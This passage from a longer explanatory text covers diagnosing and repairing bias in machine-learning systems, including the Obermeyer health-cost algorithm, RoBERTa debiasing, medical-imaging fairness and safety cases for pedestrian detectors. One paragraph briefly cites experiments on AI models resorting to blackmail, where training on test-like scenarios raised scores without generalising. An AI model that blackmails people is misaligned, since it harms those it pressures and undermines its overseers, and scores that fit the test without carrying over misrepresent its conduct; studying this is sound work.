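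American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Many choose the patients with commercial software that scores each person's risk. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

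Obermeyer and colleagues could see the software's inputs, outputs and objective, and found that its label was each patient's total medical cost. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients, so accurate cost predictions would make Black patients look healthier than they were. A shortage of data might also have been suspected, because Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, but adding more of their records would only have made the model's estimate of the same cost gap more precise.

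Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models the same way on the same two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
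| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

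They measured this reduction on existing records, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients received help. The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of the highest-risk group from 17.7% to 46.5%, doesn't show this either. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill.

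Doctors could also have corrected the scores, because they made many of the final decisions about enrolment. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Chance could easily explain that difference. A better label would have done much more than human review did here. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

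Obermeyer and colleagues did not settle why less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. They discuss poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors, among other reasons. Cost is a poor label for need whichever reason matters most, so they could choose the repair without knowing which one it was. Someone trying to make care itself more equal would have to investigate the reasons further.

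When no better label exists, developers can still choose the inputs. Distance to the nearest clinic, for instance, may help predict cost because it affects how often people seek care, while revealing little about how ill they are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected.

### Debiasing a model before fine-tuning

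A plausible diagnosis can also lead to a remedy that achieves almost nothing. Suppose a company fine-tunes RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to identify occupations from online biographies, and the classifier recognises male surgeons more often than female ones. RoBERTa already associates some jobs with "he" and others with "she", so the company would naturally suspect pretraining. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reducing this bias before fine-tuning makes the classifier less biased.

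They used over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. To reduce the bias in RoBERTa they used SentDebias, a method that finds directions in the model's numerical representations that correspond to gender and subtracts them:

new h = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩vⱼ.

Here h is a word's representation, each vⱼ is one of the directions, ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ is how far h extends along vⱼ, and γ sets the treatment's strength, normally 1. The treatment weakened RoBERTa's association between pronouns and jobs, as intended, but after fine-tuning the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even with γ set to 50, bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with that in the untreated model.

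Steed and colleagues also tried leaving out pretraining. Overall accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern across occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93.

The fine-tuning data then seemed the more likely cause. Across all the researchers' models, a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that were about women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's recognition rate to men's. The researchers therefore balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation and fine-tuned again. This also had little effect, and the new pattern had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Balancing the numbers doesn't change how biographies describe men and women, so the share of women may only have been a sign of some other difference in the text.

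A second task suggests why neither repair was enough. Steed and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, using nearly 130,000 examples. Such classifiers wrongly flag harmless comments that mention certain groups, including gay people. The researchers removed the suspected sources separately and together.

| Pretraining | Comments mentioning the groups in the fine-tuning data | Correlation with the original pattern of bias |
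|---|---|---|
| Kept | Removed | 0.93 |
| Left out | Kept | 0.64 |
| Left out | Removed | 0.09 |

Pretraining and the fine-tuning data could evidently largely substitute for each other as causes of the original pattern, as the bad labels and deepened shadows did in the pedestrian example. It disappeared only when both causes were removed. Few developers would accept that repair, because leaving out pretraining alone cut accuracy on the unaltered comments from 94.3% to 67.4%.

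Despite these failures, a remedy applied before the final fine-tuning may still work. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned a language model with an objective that discourages bias. They then replaced its last layer and fine-tuned it on a new task with no further measures against bias. They tested this on four kinds of task, including toxicity and occupations, and reported that it was effective. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because fine-tuning can partly overwrite biases from pretraining.

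Steed and colleagues studied only classifiers for English text. People now often adapt a large model just by writing a prompt, with no fine-tuning to overwrite its biases. In 2025, researchers found that a pretrained model's biases can carry over through prompting. The best place to intervene therefore depends on how people will adapt the model.

### Datasets that look alike but need different remedies

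Suppose developers are training a program to recognise skin cancer in two groups of equal size. In the training data, 30% of group A's lesions are cancerous and 10% of group B's. In both groups, a certain dark patch is four times as likely to appear on a cancer as on a harmless lesion. Multiplying the odds of cancer by four gives the odds that a lesion with the patch is cancerous, and dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives the probability:

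- Group A: (30/70) × 4 ≈ 1.71, or 63%
- Group B: (10/90) × 4 ≈ 0.44, or 31%
- Both groups together: (20/80) × 4 = 1, or 50%

Ordinary training can produce the first two answers if the image reveals the patient's group. *Adversarial training* penalises a network when a second network can infer the group from the first network's internal numbers. This penalty pushes the first network towards answering 50% for everyone.

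If cancer really is more common in group A among the patients who will use the program, the ordinary model is right, and the adversarial one would understate the risk for group A and overstate it for group B. But if the true rate is 20% in both groups, and the records differ only because of who could get to a clinic, then 50% is the right answer and the ordinary model would be wrong about both groups. The training data are identical in the two cases, so nobody can choose between the models by analysing those data alone.

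Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, develop this argument for medical images. They say a dataset has no bias of this kind if adding features that reveal a patient's group to the visible signs of disease does not improve the model's prediction of the label. They identify three ways a dataset can break this condition. In each, the model should use the difference between groups if that difference is legitimate and will persist where people use the model, and ignore it otherwise.

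| What differs between groups | A difference the model should use | A difference it should ignore | Remedy for a difference it should ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: how common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to clinics distorts the recorded rate of skin disease | Collect more data, rebalance, or remove information about the group |
| Presentation: how the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later than others, when the disease is more advanced | Collect better data |
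| Annotation: how people or software assign the label | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software that extracts labels from written reports does worse in Spanish than in English | Label the data again by consistent rules |

For the differences in the second column, Jones and colleagues recommend ordinary training, sometimes with the patient's group as an extra input. Adversarial training on age would make a program for Alzheimer's disease worse by discarding a real risk factor. Rebalancing wouldn't repair the labels from Spanish reports, because the added reports would have equally poor labels.

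Presentation is the hardest of the three to deal with, because the same features can be signs of both disease and group membership. Jones and colleagues suggest that this may explain a puzzling result from other researchers, who turned some pictures in a standard collection grey to create a bias and found that adversarial training made the classifier worse. Greying a picture marks the group but also changes how the object looks, so adversarial training may have removed information the classifier needed.

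This explanation is a conjecture, and the six medical examples are illustrations rather than experiments. Real datasets can contain several of these differences at once, and Jones and colleagues knew of no method for images that could preserve the legitimate ones while removing the rest. However, their claim that the cases look alike applies only to the training data. In the skin cancer example, developers could tell the cases apart with a representative, correctly diagnosed sample of the patients who will use the program. Records of how patients came to be in the training data would also help.

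### Trying a remedy on faults made to order

Real data seldom include the correct answers, so Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) used artificial data in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They generated cases from a known rule, damaged the training data in a chosen way, applied a remedy and tested the resulting model on undamaged data.

The remedy they studied most was a training constraint called *equalized odds*, which requires a model to have the same rate of correct positive predictions and the same rate of false alarms in both groups. Blum and Stangl had already proved that this constraint can fully undo one kind of damage, the loss of positive cases from a minority group. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, equal true rates of positive cases in the two groups, and a limit on the amount of noise.

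Akpinar and colleagues tested how much data the remedy needs. Their model was a logistic regression with seven adjustable numbers, and the minority made up 20% of the cases. They averaged the results over 50 repetitions and over different amounts of damage. With 300 training examples, the constrained model agreed with the best possible rule on 83.7% of test cases, rising to 94.2% with 3,000 examples and 98.2% with 30,000. Even though the remedy matched the cause, it did worse than no remedy when the damage was mild and the data were limited. With 3,000 examples, an ordinary model without the constraint was closer to the best rule if no more than 20% of the minority's positive cases were missing.

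The constraint failed badly when the groups' true rates differed. In one test, 80% of majority cases and 50% of minority cases should have been positive, and 40% of the minority's positive cases were missing from the training data. The constrained model agreed with the best rule on only 42.3% of minority cases, even though it had 30,000 training examples.

Equalized odds also failed when labels were less accurate in one group. Suppose half of the people in each group are positive, and a model follows the true rule perfectly. If 40% of the majority's labels and 20% of the minority's are wrong, the model will appear to be 60% accurate for the majority and 80% accurate for the minority. Equalized odds requires this difference to be removed, so training moves the model away from the true rule.

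In another simulation, Akpinar and colleagues used a different remedy, which removes the correlation between a person's group and the other features. The remedy seemed to help more as the damage increased when they evaluated the model on the damaged data, but it did not significantly improve performance on clean data.

The artificial datasets were very simple, with three features and 40% of the labels wrong in most of the tests. Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating the results as proof of what will work in practice. The results do show that a popular remedy can fail when its assumptions don't hold, but not how often this happens in real systems.

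### Whether to test before acting

The developers of the pedestrian detector can use rough probabilities to decide whether to investigate further. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that its misses at night come from a shortage of night images (cause A), and a 40% chance that they come from people whom the annotators overlooked (cause B). Buying images removes 80% of the misses if A is the cause but only 10% if B is. Correcting the labels does the reverse. If they buy images at once, the expected reduction is

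0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%.

Correcting the labels without first testing for the cause would remove 38% on average. With a perfect test, the matching repair would remove 80%. If the test is right 80% of the time whichever cause is at work, the expected reduction is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%.

The developers could also lower the confidence the detector needs at night before the car treats a shape as a person. If this removed 60% of the misses whatever the cause, while adding false alarms, it would be a better choice than buying images immediately, but not as good as running either test.

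With these figures, acting on a guess that is right with probability p removes 10 + 70p percent of the misses, and following a test that is right with probability q removes 10 + 70q percent, so the test helps only if q is greater than p. If the developers were already 90% sure of cause A, a test that is right 80% of the time couldn't change their decision, because A would still be 69% likely after a result that pointed to B. To beat the lower threshold as well, the test must be right more than 71% of the time.

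Delay can reverse the ranking. Suppose the company will replace the detector after a year, and the test takes three months, during which the car keeps failing to detect people.

| Plan | Misses removed if the test takes no time | Misses removed over the year if it takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| Buy night images at once | 52% | 52% |
| Lower the threshold and leave it there | 60% | 60% |
| Run a test that is right 80% of the time, then repair | 66% | 49.5% |
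| Run a perfect test, then repair | 80% | 60% |
| Lower the threshold while running the 80% test, then repair and restore the threshold | 66% | 64.5% |
| Lower the threshold while running a perfect test, then repair and restore the threshold | 80% | 75% |
| Buy images at once, and correct the labels if misses have hardly fallen after three months | 80% | 73% |

With a three-month delay, waiting for the 80% test is worse than acting on the first guess. The developers do better if they lower the threshold in the meantime. The last plan uses the repair itself as the test, which is reasonable here because a fall of 80% is easy to distinguish from a fall of 10%, but it requires enough money for a second repair. A team that can pay for both repairs could make them at the start and might never need to know which one worked.

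The comparison changes when the wrong repair does harm, as adversarial training can. If the wrong repair increased the misses by 20%, acting at once would remove only 0.6 × 80% − 0.4 × 20% = 40% of them on average. Some remedies also exclude each other. For example, developers cannot give a model the patient's age as an input and also train it to ignore age.

The calculation's exact numbers matter less than its two assumptions, that only one cause is at work and that one of the available repairs matches it. In Steed and colleagues' toxicity experiment, removing either source of bias alone left much of the bias in place, so using a test to pick one source as "the cause" would have led to a disappointing repair.

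Some tests need little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the health-cost case and reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. The researchers already knew from Obermeyer and colleagues' work which label to expect, so this was easier than finding an unsuspected fault. The method also can't suggest a label that nobody has recorded.

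### Diagnosis first or measured improvement

Jones and colleagues argue that every remedy rests on assumptions about the cause of the bias, so developers should state and examine those assumptions first. Akpinar and colleagues add that a correction that ignores the source of the bias can hide the real problem. Many engineers instead accept whatever lowers the error rate. Dooley and colleagues searched for fairer face recognition networks, and Jain and colleagues deleted harmful training pictures. Both narrowed gaps between groups without first establishing why the gaps existed.

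The health-care case supports diagnosing the cause before choosing a remedy, although it ended with a measured improvement. The manufacturer had used cost as the label, and the model trained on chronic conditions was worse by that measure, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost. A team comparing remedies by their accuracy on the recorded label would have kept the biased version. The improvement appears only when someone measures illness, and Obermeyer and colleagues knew to do so because they had asked what the software was meant to predict.

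Steed and colleagues' results support measuring the effects of a remedy. Debiasing RoBERTa and balancing the biographies both followed from sensible diagnoses, but when the researchers measured the finished classifier, they found that both had failed. If they had measured only the pretrained model, they would have counted debiasing RoBERTa as a success.

Anthropic's 2026 experiments on blackmail give each side some support. The advice about ethical dilemmas worked although nobody had established the cause, but training on scenarios like those in the tests produced good scores that didn't carry over to unfamiliar situations. An improvement also doesn't prove that the theory behind a remedy is right. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment of the same year, for example, documents about good conduct and documents about bad conduct had much the same effect on conversation.

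Developers can therefore accept a repair on measured improvement alone if the test uses correct labels for the outcome that matters and includes situations that weren't used to design the repair. The test should report both each group's errors and the gap between groups, since in Gwilliam and colleagues' experiments the mix of training faces that gave the most equal accuracy across groups led to lower accuracy for every group than a balanced mix did. Developers who can't get such a test need to diagnose the cause at least well enough to know how their measurements could be misleading.

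A diagnosis also helps predict whether a repair will still work after later changes. In the toxicity experiment, removing every mention of the groups from the fine-tuning data eliminated the original pattern of bias in a classifier without pretraining. A company that had tested the repair on such a classifier could reasonably have adopted it. If the company later switched to a pretrained model for better accuracy, most of the old pattern would return, even though the fine-tuning data hadn't changed.

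## Arguing for safety when the cause remains uncertain

A company that has repaired its pedestrian detector must decide whether to let the car drive at night. It may not know why the detector missed people, or whether the repair removed the cause or only compensated for it. Safety engineers address such doubts in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A cause can remain unknown if other evidence shows that the harm it could do is limited.

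### Four categories of evidence

Burton, whose causal chain runs from a flaw in development to an accident, sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

1. **Measured failure rate.** Developers run the whole system on test cases and count how often it breaks its safety requirements.
2. **Properties of the model.** They test for particular weaknesses, such as consecutive misses, sensitivity to small changes in the image, or unreliable confidence scores. When a detector reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time.
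3. **Operation-time measures.** They estimate what share of the model's dangerous errors other parts of the car catch while it drives. Burton calls this share *diagnostic coverage*.
4. **Design-time measures.** They change the training data, the model or the permitted conditions of use, then repeat the measurements to see whether the change worked.

Burton expects that a measured failure rate will rarely be enough, because nobody can test every situation. The other evidence helps developers interpret that rate. If they know that the detector mostly misses dark figures, they can test more of those. If they also know how many of these misses the radar catches, they can estimate how often the car will fail to react. Even so, going from test results to safety on the road takes what Burton calls a "leap of faith", which developers should make as small as possible. He expects that for many applications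 they will be able to complete the argument only by narrowing what the system has to do.

### Causes that engineers list without testing

Burton illustrates the approach with a table for a pedestrian detector. These are five of its rows, partly reworded.

| Error | Weakness | Listed cause | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Under-specification, lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with another sensor |
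| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | The network reacts to minor changes in its input | Training on deliberately disturbed images | Proof that changes below a certain size can't alter the answer |
| False alarm | Reliance on a shortcut | Spurious correlations in the training data | Better choice of training data | Plausibility checks |
| False alarm | Poor generalisation | Distribution shift | None | Detection of inputs unlike the training data |
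| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence scores | Uncalibrated output values | Rescaling of the scores | None |

Developers can check the cause in the last row directly by comparing confidence scores with results. Under-specification is much harder to check. Burton doesn't define it in the table, but elsewhere he describes developers using training data in place of a detailed specification of safe behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues use the word differently, for a training pipeline that can return many equally good models. A lack of scalable oversight means, roughly, that people can't check enough of what the model does.

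Both are plausible reasons for a detector to miss people in unfamiliar conditions. But the entry records an engineer's judgement about detectors in general, not the result of an experiment on this one. To test that judgement here, developers would have to specify the missing conditions, build a new training set that includes them and retrain the network.

Burton's metric for the balanced training set doesn't provide this test either. It measures the data's coverage of the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. A training set could include every combination of weather, lighting and clothing and still lack some labels because annotators overlooked people in the dark. The developers would then get a perfect coverage score, but the system would still miss people in the dark.

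Burton wants researchers to support engineers' judgements about causes with measured correlations. These would help, but they can be confounded. Comparing the camera's output with another sensor's is less vulnerable to a wrong judgement about the cause. A radar can detect a man in a dark coat whether the camera's network missed him because of bad labels or too few night images.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

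The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two documents that cover this kind of failure in cars. The older one, ISO 21448, distinguishes an *insufficiency of specification*, a gap in what the developers required of the system, from a *performance insufficiency*, a limit on what the technology can do (ISO, 2022). Developers have to identify potential insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them, and judge whether the car's response is acceptable. They also have to evaluate the risk from scenarios not yet identified and monitor for problems after release. A team could do most of this without knowing whether its detector's weakness at night came from the labels or from a shortage of images.

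ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, focuses more on how such weaknesses arise. It proposes a causal model of their sources, which developers use to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. Hawkins (2025) summarises its rules on data in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must analyse their datasets for potential insufficiencies, the root causes of these insufficiencies and whether they could violate a safety requirement. They must then specify countermeasures and link each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) connects these dataset requirements with the triggering conditions and insufficiencies of ISO 21448.

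According to Hawkins's summary, developers must identify root causes, but they do not have to show by retraining that a root cause produces the errors. They can use structured guesswork instead. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one method, HAZOP, in which analysts apply words such as "No", "Less" and "Wrong" to a dataset to find possible faults. For the pedestrian detector, "Less" might lead them to the shortage of night images and "Wrong" to the boxes that annotators forgot to draw. The method depends on expert judgement, and it lists possible causes without showing which ones produce the errors.

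Hawkins works through an example in which developers build a road-sign detector for British roads. The detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. The developers start with about 52,000 German images and require examples of every feasible combination of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage. They count the images, find too few with heavy rain, and add artificial ones.

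No detector had failed in the rain, so adding these images is a precaution rather than a response to a diagnosed error. It is sensible when the extra images are easy to produce, although artificial rain may differ from real rain in ways that affect a network. The method also works only for conditions on the list. Hawkins describes how the developers remove German signs that don't occur in Britain, but not how they add British signs that don't occur in Germany. Inspecting the existing images wouldn't reveal those missing signs, just as attribution couldn't identify the 20 missing children in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

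*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises a different objection. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a human to take over. Without such a target, developers can't say how many missed pedestrians are too many, even if they understand why the AI misses them. ISO has already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

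### Skin tone and pedestrian detection

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested three possible causes. They used BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes from New York and the San Francisco area, and sorted pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. Annotators couldn't label small figures consistently, so the comparison covers only people who fill at least 10,000 pixels. The test images contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people of this size.

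The researchers scored detectors by *average precision*, which is high when a detector finds most of the people and few of its boxes are wrong. They compared each box with the annotator's by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Under the strict rule, a box counts as correct only if this figure is at least 75%. Eight detectors trained on MS COCO, a general picture collection, averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. Under a lenient rule of 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Inaccurate boxes are less alarming than missed people, but they could still give a car the wrong position for someone.

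These are the strict scores for each test.

| Detectors | Test | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trained on MS COCO | Everyone | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 |
| | Partly hidden people left out | 74.6% | 62.1% | 12.5 |
| One design trained on BDD100K | Everyone | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 |
| | Daytime only | 63.9% | 58.4% | 5.5 |
| | Night only | 41.7% | 53.2% | −11.5 |
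| | Darker-skinned people given triple weight in training | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 |

Leaving out the partly hidden people did not narrow the gap, as it should have if darker-skinned people had scored worse because they more often stood behind something. Darkness at night is also a poor explanation, because the gap by day is nearly as wide as the overall gap. The gap reverses at night, but only 15 darker-skinned people appear in those images, so the reversal is weak evidence.

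Changing the weight tests the objective by retraining the detector on the same images. The training set had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so an objective that counts everyone equally gives the lighter-skinned group more influence. Wilson and colleagues trained ten detectors at each of several weights. Tripling the weight of darker-skinned people raised the scores of both groups by more than chance would explain. But the gap between the groups shrank by only 1.2 points, and the reported variation between runs implies a standard error about as large. The gap fell from 2.8 to 1.9 points on a broader score that averages over several overlap rules.

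So the weighting explains little of the gap under the strict rule, and a shortage of examples could still be the cause. Wilson and colleagues point out that people confuse these two causes when they blame "too little data". A small group gives the network less to learn from and also counts for less in the objective, and changing the weights fixes only the second problem.

The study's main weakness is its small test set. Repeating the training ten times shows how much the results vary with the random seed, but not how much they depend on which 100 darker-skinned people happened to be in the images. The researchers calculate that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points. Confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. All eight detectors trained on MS COCO showed the gap, but they were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people,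 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The measurement may also contribute to the gap. Boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while those in MS COCO generally don't. If one group carried more things in these images, a detector trained on MS COCO would get a lower strict score for that group without being any worse at detecting its members. The researchers trained only one design on both collections, and its gap was 9.5 points with MS COCO and 6.3 with BDD100K. The smaller gap with BDD100K fits this explanation, but the collections differ in many other ways.

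A developer writing a safety case could use these results even if the cause remains uncertain. The results give good reason to set separate targets for each group, covering both finding people and placing the boxes, and to collect a much larger test set. They don't justify claiming that reweighting has solved the problem.

### How long a test drive would have to be

Suppose the company decides to ignore causes and just measure how often the car fails. It wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that there is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of driving T hours without any is

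e^(−λT).

At exactly one failure per million hours, this probability falls to 5% when

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0 × 1,000,000 = 3 million hours.

A car that was no better than the limit would therefore drive 3 million hours without a failure at most one time in 20. One car would have to drive day and night for about 340 years to finish the test, and a fleet of 100 would need almost three and a half years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining the network produces a different system, so strictly the test has to start again.

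The calculation is also valid only if the test matches real use. Suppose the car fails 8 times per million hours at night and 0.1 times per million by day. Customers do a quarter of their driving at night, so they experience 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0.1 ≈ 2.1 failures per million hours, twice the limit. The test drivers prefer daylight and do only 2% of their driving at night, so they experience about 0.26. The unsafe car therefore has a 46% chance of completing 3 million test hours without a failure and being approved. With the customers' mix of day and night driving, the chance would be 0.2%.

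The company could avoid this mistake by measuring day and night separately. To do that, it would need to know that darkness matters, but not why the detector is worse at night. If nobody has thought of the condition that matters, such as wet leaves on the road, the testers can't make sure their tests include it often enough. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the mix of situations a car will encounter, so any measured failure rate is only an approximation.

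### Measures that don't depend on the diagnosis

Safety measures that work while the system is operating can reduce the danger from errors that developers haven't explained. Burton's examples include using radar to look for people the camera may have missed, and checking whether a pedestrian's movements from one moment to the next are physically possible. The car can also slow down in bad weather, which gives it more time to react to a late detection. In Hawkins's road-sign system, the software that prepares the images can reject those that are too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state.

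Developers can use these measures without knowing what went wrong in training, but they need to know something about when errors occur. A ban on driving on unlit roads protects the man in the dark coat only if darkness is part of what triggers the error. If the real problem is low contrast between a coat and its background, the detector may also miss him at noon in front of a black van.

Conditions can also change without warning, for example when a power cut darkens a lit street. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety includes an acceptable response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces a car out of its permitted conditions. A rule about where the car may drive is therefore not enough.

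The safety measures have drawbacks. False alarms cause unnecessary braking, which can lead to rear-end collisions, and tight restrictions may leave customers with a car they can seldom use. Developers who later find the cause of the error may be able to relax some of these measures, so diagnosis can still be worthwhile after the car is safe enough to sell.

### Protections that fail together

Engineers add a second sensor hoping it will detect what the first one misses. Suppose the camera's network misses 12% of pedestrians at night and the radar's network misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both networks will miss 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of pedestrians.

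But suppose the developers trained the radar's network on labels copied from the camera images. Wherever an annotator overlooked someone in dark clothing, both networks learned that nobody was there. Let such people make up 5% of pedestrians at night, and suppose the camera misses 80% of them and the radar 90%. The overall miss rates can still be 12% and 10% if the two networks miss about 8.4% and 5.8% of everyone else. The share of people whom both miss is now

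0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.084 × 0.058 ≈ 4.1%,

more than three times the figure for independent misses.

The plausibility check may not help these people, because it looks for detected pedestrians who vanish, and the car never detected them. One fault in the labels has therefore caused the camera, the radar and the check to fail. A lower speed limit at night would still help somewhat, because it shortens stopping distances whether or not the labels are right.

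A shared condition on the road can have the same effect. ISO gives the example of a driving assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. An accident requires one triggering condition to make the car steer wrongly and another to stop the camera from noticing that the driver is distracted, while the driver is in fact distracted. If low sun can dazzle both the road sensor and the driver camera, a single condition can cause both failures, so this combination is more likely than it seems.

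ISO 21448 recommends methods for finding such problems. They include analysing common triggering conditions and analysing the system's architecture and redundancies, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which studies the software that plans a car's path. Engineers who go through likely conditions will probably think of low sun. They are less likely to think of copied labels, which aren't a road condition. To find copied labels, they would have to trace where each component's training data came from.

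That search is easier than diagnosing the camera's misses, because the engineers don't have to prove that the labels caused any of them. Once they know that both networks depend on the same labels, they can have a separate team label the radar data. This removes a possible shared cause before anyone has shown that it does harm.

They should also test the sensors together. Among 1,000 pedestrians at night, they would expect both networks to miss about 12 people if the misses were independent and about 41 with the copied labels, a difference that is easy to see. This test could fail to detect a rarer shared cause. If the overlooked people made up 0.05% of pedestrians instead of 5%, they would add only about one joint miss in every 2,800 people, on top of more than 30 that would occur anyway.

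### Uncertainty about the argument itself

A safety case can be wrong even when every measurement in it is accurate. Suppose the company's evidence shows one failure per million hours, provided that the camera and radar fail independently. The engineers are 95% sure that they do. If they don't, the rate is 100 per million hours. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 6 failures per million hours.

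Five of those six come from the 5% chance that the assumption is false. More test driving under the same assumption would hardly change this figure, but a joint test of the two sensors could change it a lot.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine where this sort of uncertainty comes from in arguments about autonomous systems, aiming to bring those arguments closer to the standard engineers expect of conventional safety-critical systems. They identify several extensions to existing methods but claim only that a combination of them "may go some way" to closing the gaps. That caution seems right, because a better-organised argument can expose a weak assumption but can't supply the missing evidence for it.

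Writing down a causal model of the conditions in which the system works can expose such assumptions. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with structural causal models, which represent each variable as the result of its direct causes. The models cover the environment, the context and the system's internal state, and define the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. They are meant to be readable by people and verifiable by machines.

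For the pedestrian detector, such a model might make image contrast depend on street lighting, clothing and the camera's exposure, and the chance of a miss depend on contrast. Engineers could then ask how likely a miss would be if the company kept the car off unlit roads. The probability under this intervention, P(miss | do(lit roads only)), might differ from the miss rate recorded on lit roads, because those roads may also have slower traffic and fewer people in dark coats for reasons unrelated to the lighting.

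The engineers still have to choose the variables and arrows, and the data often can't show which choices are right. When Zhang and colleagues reversed one arrow, they got different shares of the blame. A computer can verify that a conclusion follows from the model, but not that the model includes everything that matters on the road. If the engineers left out the copied labels, their model would treat the camera and the radar as independent, and they would calculate a joint miss rate of 1.2% instead of 4.1%.
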